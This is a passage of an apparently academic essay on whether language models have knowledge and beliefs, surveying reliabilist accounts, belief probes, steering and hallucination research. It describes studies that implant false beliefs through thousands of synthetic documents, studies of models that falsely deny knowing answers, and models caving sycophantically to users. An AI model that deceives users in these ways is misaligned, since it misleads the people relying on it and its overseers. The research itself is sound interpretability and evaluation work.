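| Justified true belief | Passes | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | No useful test | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | No settled test | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | Passes | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Philosophers thus most often favoured the definition that nobody knows how to test in a model. But their ratings need careful interpretation, because the researchers left out the requirement about implications to keep the survey short. Respondents were therefore judging plain true belief, which is much weaker than the definition Llama 3 failed to meet. The researchers also suspect that the word "useful" put some people off the statement about predictive success.

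When asked whether language models currently have knowledge in practice, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists were split, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. The rest were undecided or thought the question too unclear. When asked whether models can have knowledge in theory, 33% of philosophers said no and 24% said yes, compared with 21% and 55% of computer scientists. Some of the opposition was therefore to existing models rather than to models in general. Anyone who thinks it is a category mistake to credit a model with knowledge should say no to both questions, and only a third of the philosophers said no to the second.

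Fierro and colleagues don't say when they ran the survey, but they posted the results in October 2024, so respondents were thinking of models that are now at least two years old. The groups were also small, so 11% of the philosophers is about six people. The results are good evidence that experts disagreed about what knowledge requires, but weak evidence of what they would say about current systems.

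### How ordinary people use the word

A definition of knowledge should presumably relate to what people mean by "know". In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues investigated that meaning in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Their 1,295 participants matched the US population in age, gender and political affiliation. Each read 16 short descriptions of a man named Steve and judged whether he knew a claim, either that nitrous oxide emissions accelerate climate change or that an astrophysical phenomenon called Galactic Pulse exists.

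The researchers varied whether the claim was true in the story, whether Steve was confident or uncertain, and whether he was open-minded. They also varied the support he had for the claim, which could be strong or weak and could come from science, his own political party or the opposing one. Because every combination could occur, they could estimate the effect of each factor separately.

Steve's confidence had the largest effect on whether people said he knew the claim. Making him uncertain reduced the share who said so by 42 percentage points, while making the claim false reduced it by 18. The quality of his justification made little difference, and open-mindedness made none. About half of the judgements credited Steve with knowing something false when he was confident, but only 31% credited him with knowledge when he was uncertain about Galactic Pulse, which in the story existed and had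 strong scientific support.

This finding may partly reflect loose speech. People who say that Steve "knows" something false may mean that he feels sure, as people did when they "knew" who would win the 2016 election. *Actual Knowledge* defends the stricter view that when we represent someone as knowing something, we represent their mind as related to the actual world. It argues that this is why knowledge supports learning from others, since when you ask a neighbour who knows the way, you want the route that will actually get you there. The low score for an uncertain Steve fits the traditional analysis fairly well, since an uncertain person may not have an outright belief.

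Fischer and colleagues asked about a person, and people may judge machines differently. But if they apply the same standard, a chatbot will get credit for knowing things because it sounds sure, and developers can train a model to sound sure. A careful model that says "probably" when it is right will then get less credit than it deserves.

### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

One can propose that models have a different kind of knowledge, instead of asking whether they meet a standard designed for people. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, call it instrumental knowledge. A model has it when it can successfully answer a wide enough range of questions, usually with true and relevant answers.

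They suggest that this ability comes from working out what task a text sets. "TL;DR", for example, usually comes before a summary, so a model that recognises the task can better predict the words that follow. They think this goes beyond the rules and patterns of language, but it needn't involve much grasp of the world. A system might translate well between two languages by learning how their phrases correspond, without any idea of the objects the phrases describe.

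Worldly knowledge, by contrast, requires using a world model, which Yildirim and Paul define as a representation that preserves the causal structure of some part of the world. For example, you know that a ball will stay on top of a box more easily than a box on top of a ball, because you can imagine how the two would move. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times which arrangement is easier to balance, and it was right every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten. Someone picturing the objects would hardly notice the change. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model might have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works less well for rarer phrases. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so this is weak evidence about current systems, but it illustrates how a model can have one kind of knowledge without the other.

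Yildirim and Paul do not think that models are limited to instrumental knowledge. A network has too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to compress it, and one efficient way to compress descriptions of events is to represent whatever produced the events. Othello-GPT suggests that this can happen. The evidence from ordinary language was weaker. Abdou and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 between the distances separating colours inside language models and the distances people perceive. Yildirim and Paul expect models to learn as much about the world as their tasks reward, and a rough grasp is often enough. People can predict whether spilled water will run left or right, for example, without simulating every drop.

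The journal version of the article, *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2024), changed the definition of instrumental knowledge slightly, to "knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument". This raises the question of who is using the instrument.

### "The map does not know the way home"

Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied later in 2024, in *LLMs don't know anything*, arguing that a language model is a tool and its users are people. A map doesn't know the way home, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic, because the knowledge belongs to whoever makes and uses them. In their view, a language model has no tasks of its own either, and its answers count as true and relevant only by human standards.

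They also object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists use for what an animal learns by acting and seeing what happens, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. They argue that predicting the next word is a different kind of ability. Suppose you see lights on a wall repeatedly turn green, yellow, then red. You can predict that green will follow red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would stop it. They argue that no amount of such prediction could supply the idea of one thing *making* another happen, which children develop through their own purposeful actions and by watching other people's.

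Yildirim and Paul concede that it takes "a leap of faith" to credit language models with causal models of the world. Goddu and colleagues count three leaps: that a model of something could become the thing it models, that detecting statistical patterns could yield causal knowledge, and that a language model is an agent.

The comparison with a map is persuasive for a bare network that nobody is running, but less so for a system that searches, runs code, reads the error message and tries something else. Such a system responds to the results of its own actions, which is close to what psychologists mean by instrumental learning. Training in which a program checks the answers is even more like a rat learning to press a lever. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the system is still doing our tasks, but an accountant does other people's sums, and nobody concludes that she knows no arithmetic.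 She does have her own reasons for taking the job, and it is unclear whether a model has anything similar. So their objection depends heavily on the premise that only an agent with its own purposes can know things, which they assert more than they argue for.

### Paul's proposal

Yildirim and Paul published a response, and Paul has continued to develop the idea. In *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, a lecture to neuroscientists that October, Paul (2024) suggested that one can think of a language model as realising a certain type of mind, with its own type of knowledge. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a map.

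Her proposal of January 2026 brings instrumental knowledge closer to the traditional analysis. Instrumental belief takes the place of ordinary belief, and reliability provides the justification. One can apply this to aspirin roughly as follows:

1. It is true that aspirin lowers fever.
2. The model has an instrumental belief that it does. It relies on the claim in producing its answers, however one phrases the question.
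3. The process behind those answers is reliable for questions of this kind, which justifies the belief.
4. So the model has instrumental knowledge that aspirin lowers fever, even if it has no model of how drugs act on bodies.

To have worldly knowledge of the same fact, an LLM would have to use a model of drugs and bodies to grasp what the claim describes. Most people who take aspirin do this to some extent. They understand that the tablet they swallow does something inside them that cools them down.

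### Does this find knowledge or redefine it?

Yildirim and Paul were fairly open about changing the concept of knowledge. They wrote of a "Kuhnian moment", a revolution in what people take knowledge to involve. They also said that instrumental knowledge must include some worldly content to count as knowledge in the ordinary sense, so by their own account a purely instrumental knower doesn't know anything in that sense. If "knowledge" just means the ability to answer questions well, nobody needs an argument to show that models have it, and Goddu and colleagues needn't dispute any facts.

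The 2026 version is harder to dismiss as relabelling. Reliabilists since Goldman have treated reliability as justification in people, so the step about justification doesn't change the concept of knowledge. For a reliabilist who accepts the other steps, the remaining question is whether an instrumental belief is a belief. If it is, the reliabilist should conclude that the model knows the fact in the ordinary sense, and "instrumental" describes only how it knows. If it only serves some of the functions of a belief, the resulting knowledge only serves some of the functions of knowledge. An internalist can reject the conclusion in either case, since a model could be reliable without having any reasons.

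The new term is still useful if it helps predict where a system will go wrong. Someone who credits GPT-4 with knowledge of balls and boxes would expect it to cope with spheres and cubes, while someone who credits it with only instrumental knowledge would test unusual wordings first and find the mistake. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about what models can do to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. The new term doesn't settle those disagreements, but both sides can use it to decide what to test.

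### Which standard for which purpose

People have different reasons for asking what a machine knows. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues note that people ask the related question of what machines *understand* both when judging a system's intelligence and when evaluating whether it is safe to use. These purposes call for different standards.

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer should use a reliabilist or predictive standard. An adult with a fever who asks whether aspirin will help needs a system that is usually right about such questions, and has little need for a theory of its mind. The standard should also cover related claims, because people act on more than the answer to their question. A parent who asks the same question about a feverish child also needs to know that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children, a rare but dangerous illness. A system that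 said aspirin reduces fever but missed this risk would be a bad adviser, even though its answer was true. Unusual questions call for more caution, since purely instrumental knowledge is likely to fail there first.

Whether people are justified in believing a discovery is a separate question from whether the system that produced it deserves credit. If a system produces a proof and a proof checker accepts it, people are justified in believing the theorem, whatever the system believed. Under the virtue standard, the system deserves credit only if it succeeded through skill. If a program proposes ten thousand compounds at random and a trial shows that one of them lowers fever, the researchers know from the trial that the compound works, but the program found it by luck. A program that proposed three compounds, all of which worked, would have a much stronger claim to credit, and a stronger one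 still if its record held up on other diseases.

Describing a system's mind takes more than counting right answers, because we also have to find out whether it has beliefs at all, whether those beliefs are coherent, and whether it uses a model of the world or only patterns of phrasing. *Deflating Deflationism (2025)* examines arguments against attributing minds to language models, including those that offer a different causal explanation of the behaviour, and finds none of them decisive. It concludes that everyday practice gives us some reason, which further evidence could defeat, to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to models, as long as we understand these in a metaphysically undemanding way. The experiment with Steve suggests where such evidence might come from. If people ordinarily attribute knowledge mainly to whoever sounds sure, then a model's confident tone is a poor reason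 to think that it believes what it says.

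## Testing whether a model believes what it says

A single right answer is not much better evidence of belief than a confident tone. Stronger tests exist, but what they should measure depends on what a belief is.

### Four accounts of belief

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that the most common view treats a belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state that takes a stand on whether some claim is true. Philosophers disagree about what taking a stand involves. Krzanowski and Lipińska consider it conscious assent, which experimenters cannot measure until there is an agreed test for consciousness.

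Dispositionalists hold that believing something means tending to act and reason as though it were true. Someone who believes that aspirin lowers fever will take it when feverish and expect their temperature to fall. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes narrow versions of this view, which count only behaviour and other mental states, from wide versions, which also count tendencies to have conscious experiences. Only the narrow versions allow that a machine with no conscious experiences could have beliefs.

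Interpretationists say that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a system's beliefs as the views that would have to be true for its actions to promote its goals. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) applied interpretationism to the idea that a language model is like a library, which passes on its authors' meanings and has none of its own. They pointed out that models can invent a name and use it to refer to something new. Beliefs and intentions would easily explain this, so an interpretationist can say that the model has them. They added that, under interpretationism, very simple creatures could have beliefs too.

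Representationalists look for an internal state that represents a fact and functions as a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information isn't enough, because imagining and supposing also represent the world. A network might represent aspirin lowering fever without believing that it does, just as a novelist can represent a murder without believing it happened. David Chalmers has called for research he names propositional interpretability, which would identify a system's attitudes from its internal workings. Ideally, it would produce a running log of what the system believes and wants, and how strongly.

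Several of these accounts face the same objection. If beliefs must be able to change in response to strong evidence, a model whose weights are fixed after training may seem to have none. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do change their answers in response to new information within a conversation. A model might therefore have occurrent beliefs, which are active at a given moment, even if it lacks lasting ones.

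### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't spend the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can inspect and edit every number inside an open model, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore recommend looking inside the model for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They give four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

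- **Accuracy.** The tags should mostly be right on settled questions that the model had every chance to learn about. To test this, read the tags for a few hundred such claims and count the errors.
- **Coherence.** Sentences with the same meaning should get the same tag, a sentence and its negation should get opposite tags, and the method should work on combinations such as "aspirin lowers fever and Paris is in France". To test this, reword, negate and combine the claims.
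- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the tags should work for drugs, cities and numbers. To test this, develop the method on one subject and try it on another.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the tags. To test this, change a tag and see whether the output changes as it would if the belief had changed.

Uniformity is the most debatable criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, because a network that stored truths about drugs and truths about cities in unrelated ways might still track both, but researchers would have trouble finding them.

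A tester without access to the weights can still check coherence and some of what the dispositionalist cares about by asking questions.

### Rephrase the question

The best-known example of a model failing when a question is rephrased is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. The researchers also trained models on invented facts stated in one order, and those models could not retrieve the facts in the other order.

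Later work has reduced the problem by changing the training data. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate on reversals from almost zero to 50%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to word order, not to a misunderstanding of inverse relations. Models trained on facts in both orders did about equally well in both directions.

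A model that passes such a test may still lack a unified belief. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined networks that had learned to reverse facts and found little evidence of a single representation for each fact. The networks seemed to store the two directions separately, like a notebook with unconnected entries for "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice".

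A model may also fail a reversal test even though it has the belief. People often find it easier to translate a word from a foreign language than into it, and we don't conclude that they have no belief about what the word means. GPT-4 could reverse a fact given in its prompt, so its trouble was with retrieval. Some reversals are also invalid, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns. Aspirin lowers fever, for example, but a model asked to name a drug that lowers fever could correctly answer paracetamol. A fair test would ask for several drugs that lower fever and check whether aspirin is on the list.

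### Ask for consequences

A person who has only memorised a sentence can repeat it in many wordings, but will find it harder to work out what follows from it and act accordingly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this in models by deliberately giving them false beliefs, so they knew where each belief had come from. For each of 24 false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

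They then set tasks that never mentioned the false claim. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models trained on the documents generally used the claim in all three kinds of task, except when the claim was absurd. A model that had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

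But models that had only read the claim in a persuasive prompt did nearly as well, and they may just have been following instructions. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to distinguish belief from instruction-following by counting only responses that used the claim without citing the prompt as its source. An untrained copy of Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 other false claims, each with its claim in the prompt, and to 86% with 10,000 claims. Rewarding the model directly for not mentioning the prompt raised the rate again but, as they acknowledge, made it harder to trust, because a model can learn to leave out the source without coming to believe the claim.

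Choices can also reveal what a model treats as true or important. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models from four families choose between pairs of imaginary drugs, policies or software products. Each drug had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither drug in a pair was better on everything. For each model, they fitted the formula

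$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, d_f,$$

where *p* is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's advantage on attribute *f*, and $\beta_f$ is the weight the model's earlier choices implied for that attribute. The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute that the model named as most important matched the one the formula picked out only 61% of the time.

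The models chose as if they had stable priorities but could only partly report them, which Freedman and Toni call "superficial belief". An interpretationist should find the 80.4% encouraging, but it is better evidence of priorities than of beliefs, because a model could weigh safety heavily without having any view about whether a particular drug is safe. The mismatch in the reasons raises a separate question about faithfulness. It doesn't count much against belief, since people also misjudge why they chose something.

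### Push back

Slocum and colleagues challenged their models by telling them that their training had included something false and asking them to answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had got the claim from a prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Making a model reason for longer had almost no effect.

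The gravity example shows why one challenge isn't enough to test whether a model believes what it says. The model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A dispositionalist could say the model half-believed the law. People can half-believe things too, for instance when they call a superstition nonsense but follow it anyway.

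Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how well a belief holds up alongside everything else the model accepts. A model might give the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They define the stability of a believed claim *P* as

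$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x},$$

where *x* ranges over the other statements the model doesn't reject, including those on which it has no view, and *t* is the threshold for belief. To use invented numbers, suppose a model doesn't reject 200 other medical statements, and its probability that aspirin lowers fever stays above the threshold given 150 of them. The claim then has a stability of 0.75.

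The researchers estimated these probabilities from the internal activations of 12 models. Typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for what drugs treat. A belief's own probability explained less than half the variation in its stability, so stability was not just a measure of confidence. When the researchers repeatedly challenged beliefs that a model held with equal probability, the less stable ones changed more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

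A belief can be stable and stubbornly held without being true or reasonable, and a model that never gave way would fail Shanahan's requirement that believers respond to evidence. But when a model drops the aspirin claim because the user says he is a doctor, it may have changed its mind or it may be telling him what he wants to hear. Its words are the same in both cases, so there is good reason to look at its activations.

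### Look for a truth signal

Researchers look for the tags that Herrmann and Levinstein describe by training probes. They run true and false sentences through the model, record its activations *h* at one layer, and find the weights *w* for which

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}}$$

best separates the two groups. The vector *w* is then a "truth direction", and sentences that lie further along it look truer to the probe. A common score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0.

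Herrmann and Levinstein describe earlier work in which they tested an early probing method on sentences with negations. The method had been over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy on the negated sentences fell to between 40% and 60%. The original data had contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probe could have learned something other than truth.

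Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found part of the reason probes have trouble with negation by probing every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From the fourth layer on, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar sentences. But up to the tenth layer, it ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards, with false ones above true ones. By the middle layers, a probe trained the same way handled both kinds of sentence. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that trouble with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. The layer-by-layer results suggest that the choice of layer matters too.

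Probes on middle layers still generalized poorly in some cases. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on those lists scored 0.82. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a sentence substantially changed the probe's direction. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

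These failures bear on uniformity, and the evidence conflicts. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions and found that most of the probes' directions had little in common. Probes transferred between sets of trivia questions, but not to biology or mathematics, and training on all the other sets didn't fix this. However, the probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, not whether the model believed it, and a model could believe an incorrect answer.

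Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, got better results with Llama 3.3 70B. They used statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics, and probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes failed, scoring about 0.55, when the model abandoned its original answer, right or wrong, to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on every kind of example at once, including these, did well on all of them, so a general truth direction does exist in that model. However, finding it took labelled examples of each kind, and the point of reading a model's beliefs is to learn them in cases where nobody has labelled the answers.

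A probe can also classify a claim as believed when other tests show that the belief is shallow. When Slocum and colleagues applied ordinary truth probes to their false claims, the claims that came only from a prompt usually registered as true, although the model dropped them under pressure. They also trained a stricter probe to distinguish implanted falsehoods from real and implanted truths. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Even when this probe flagged a claim, that didn't prove the model disbelieved it, because the probe partly responded to how surprising or hypothetical a statement seemed.

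### Change the signal

Researchers test whether a model uses its truth signal by altering the signal, as they altered Othello-GPT's internal board. In one version, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, researchers ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true and, while it computes the answer, shift its activations towards those for false statements. If this regularly lowers the probability of "True", the model was relying on the signal.

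Ying and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the difference between the log-probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to the correct answer and to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction to the model's activations. Directions specific to one subject increased this difference by 0.05 on average, so the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered those odds by about 7%.

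This effect is small, and it mostly strengthened answers the model was already more likely to give. The direction that best detects truth across many subjects may therefore not be one the model uses. Of the four criteria, use probably has the least support. But a weak result is hard to interpret, because a network can store the same information in several places, and if only one copy is changed, the others may still determine the output. A strong result can also mislead, because pushing activations far enough in almost any direction will damage the output, so the output has to change in the specific way that a different belief would change it.

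### Recognising other people's beliefs

A separate line of research tests whether models can keep track of what *users* believe. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this called KaBLE. One task gives the model a statement like "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. The journal version, published in November 2025, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions (summarised in Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, 2025). Newer models (GPT-4o and later) were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. When the believer was someone else, as in "Mary believes that X", the difference was only 1.6%.

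In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person task in August 2026 with 10 open models and 18 ways of expressing an attitude. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I vaguely remember that X", and 28 points higher with "I believe". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points higher for false claims. We would expect this pattern if the models were judging whether the speaker is right about X instead of answering the question asked, since someone who doubts a false claim is right.

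The models' written reasoning supported the same conclusion. On false claims, they were right 25.1% of the time when they mainly checked the facts, and 75.8% of the time otherwise. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for verbs like "believe" and "think". So the models could do the task but often misread it, at least in single-turn conversations.

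Neither study shows that models lack beliefs. Three-year-olds commonly fail tests of whether they understand that other people can have false beliefs, but nobody concludes that three-year-olds have no beliefs. The models' errors are even slight evidence that they do have beliefs. If a user says "I believe that aspirin raises fever" and the model objects, its reply depends on whether the claim is true. A system that ignored this would do equally badly on true and false claims.

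### A model that plays many characters

The same network can write as a careful doctor, a quack or a pirate. One might conclude that it believes nothing and only produces what the current character would say. In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have chosen one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers.

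That is a good reason to deny that the chatbot had a belief about which object it had chosen. It applies less to the aspirin claim, because an assistant's regenerated replies would give the same answer nearly every time. One remedy is to attribute beliefs to the trained assistant instead of the bare network, and to discount what it says when playing a role. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in treating a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when nothing is pressuring it to lie. This works for a question about aspirin, but it assumes that testers can recognise pressure, and the tendency to please the user is a kind of pressure present in every ordinary conversation.

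Experiments can partly test whether anything in a model stays constant when its character changes. Al Zami and colleagues studied models that deny knowing the answer to a dangerous question when they do know it. Signals based on honest and deceptive characters mostly tracked the wording of the reply. The researchers then wrote the same denial, "I do not know the answer", into a model's replies to 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, and compared its activations. The resulting signal distinguished false denials from identically worded honest ones in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. So in some models, the activations indicate that the answer is available even while the character denies knowing it.

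A model also needs information about the truth to play a liar well. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a model whether it aimed to inform people or deceive them. To imitate a quack convincingly, a network has to make the false claims about aspirin that a quack would make, and it can do this more reliably if it represents what aspirin does.

### Does a model believe that aspirin lowers fever?

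The following results for an assistant are invented. Across forty different wordings, it says that aspirin lowers fever and never denies it. Asked why a patient's temperature fell from 39.5°C to 38°C in two hours, it picks the aspirin from a list of what he had taken, which otherwise contained only vitamins. It keeps its answer when a user insists for four turns that aspirin raises fever, but says that large trials showing no effect would change it. A middle-layer probe, trained on true and false claims about other drugs and on the negations of those claims, scores the aspirin claim as true. When researchers reverse that signal, the assistant stops recommending aspirin for fever but still correctly recommends it for headaches.

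A narrow dispositionalist and an interpretationist should both say that this assistant believes the claim. The final result provides the evidence a representationalist needs, and it is specific enough to rule out general damage to the network as the explanation. These results would not persuade someone who thinks belief requires conscious assent.

Real assistants probably do well on the questions in this example, because the claim is familiar and appears online in many wordings. This also makes the probe's result ambiguous, since the claim about aspirin is both true and often repeated. Adding false claims that people often repeat, such as that antibiotics cure flu, would help to separate truth from popularity. If the probe scored that claim as true as well, it would be measuring popularity, and the case for an internal belief about aspirin would need other evidence.

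An assistant is more likely to pass some of these tests than all of them. Suppose it passes every test except the challenge, where it gives in to a user who claims to be a pharmacologist. If it still advises the next feverish patient in the same conversation to take aspirin, the concession was probably just polite. If it now advises against aspirin, either its belief has changed or the politeness has carried over into its advice, and the difference wouldn't matter to a patient who needed the aspirin.

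## Testing whether true answers come from a reliable process

A model can believe that aspirin lowers fever and be right only by luck. Reliabilists distinguish knowledge from luck by how often the process behind the belief has produced true beliefs. Counting a model's right answers to a thousand questions is easier than saying what the count measures.

### Which process?

Suppose a model takes an exam of 1,000 questions about medicines. It answers 98% of the 900 questions about common drugs such as aspirin correctly, but only 30% of the 100 questions about obscure drugs. Its overall score is 912 out of 1,000, or 91.2%, which understates its accuracy on common drugs and greatly overstates its accuracy on obscure ones. The score also depends on the mix of questions. With 500 of each kind, the same model would score 64%.

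This is an instance of the generality problem, Goldman's difficulty in saying how broadly to describe a process. The model's answer about aspirin is a case of "answering questions", of "answering questions about common drugs" and of "answering this question in these words". The narrowest description covers a single answer, so the rate of true answers is either 0% or 100%, and every true belief would count as justified.

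Conee and Feldman, who gave the problem its best-known statement, insist that any solution be principled, because it is easy to pick a type case by case to match the verdict one already favours. They adopt William Alston's test, which counts a type as reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths across a wide range of situations we typically encounter. But we can apply this test only after we have chosen a type.

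Testers of language models have some advantage here because they can group questions by things that probably affect how the system produces its answers, such as how often a fact appears in the training text or whether the system searched. For example, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) drew 500 of its questions equally from ten bands of popularity. Testers should fix the groups before they see the results, because with enough ways to divide the questions, some division will make the model look better than it is. This rules out the most convenient choices, but it doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because two sensible groupings can still give different rates for the same answer.

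### Luck in a test score

If a test asks whether each of 100 drugs lowers fever, and 80 of them do, a model that always answers yes scores 80%. It is right about aspirin, but its answers don't depend on which drug the question names. We can detect this by taking the percentage of effective drugs for which the model answers yes and subtracting the same percentage for ineffective drugs. For this model, the difference is 100% minus 100%, or zero. A second model that answers yes for 78 of the 80 effective drugs and 4 of the 20 ineffective ones would score 94%, only 14 points higher, but its difference would be 77.5 points.

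Multiple-choice scores also don't distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge. With four options per question, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random should score about 70%.

Epistemologists have proposed two conditions that explain what is wrong with the model that always says yes. Robert Nozick's *sensitivity* condition requires that, if the claim were false, the believer would not believe it. The model fails because it would say that aspirin lowers fever whether or not it did. The *safety* condition, which Ernest Sosa and others have defended, requires that the belief could not easily have been false. The two conditions differ on far-fetched possibilities. If you were a brain in a vat, you would still believe that you weren't, so that belief is insensitive. It may still be safe, if you could not easily have been a brain in a vat.

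The belief that aspirin lowers fever counts as safe however someone formed it, because the drug's effect is a stable matter of chemistry and the belief could hardly have been false. Defenders of safety therefore also consider whether similar beliefs formed in the same way are true. The model that always answers yes fails this broader test, because the same method produces false answers about 20 other drugs.

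Nobody can make aspirin stop working to see what a model would then say, but testers can alter the question.

- **Change the drug.** Ask in the same words about omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid and does not treat fever. This approximates a test of sensitivity, although a model could pass by relying on a list that includes aspirin for a bad reason.
- **Change the evidence.** Give a system with a search tool several invented but well-designed trials that found no effect. Its answer should become less certain, but one quack's web page should make little difference.
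- **Change what shouldn't matter.** Vary the wording, the language and the random seed, and count the false answers. This tests safety.
- **Move to a neighbour.** Ask about drugs with similar names or rarer uses of aspirin. A process that could easily have gone wrong tends to go wrong here.

The cleanest test of sensitivity would be to train a model on the text of a world in which aspirin didn't work. Slocum and colleagues did something close to this when they trained models on thousands of documents asserting a falsehood, and the models generally came to use it. So a model's beliefs are sensitive to its training text, and they are sensitive to the facts only where that text is sensitive to them. Text about aspirin probably is, because textbook writers would say so if the trials had found no effect, but text repeating a popular medical myth is not. Beliefs that people get from reading depend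 on the text in much the same way.

### Why models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when a network learns to predict text.

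The argument compares generating statements with sorting them. Suppose a model has to sort a list, half of it valid statements and half errors, into the two kinds. Any network that assigns probabilities to text can do this, by calling a statement valid if its probability exceeds a cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

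where err is how often the network generates errors, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is how often it sorts wrongly, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the network gives to the statements above the cutoff and the share of text they really make up. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small. A well-calibrated network that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate many false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

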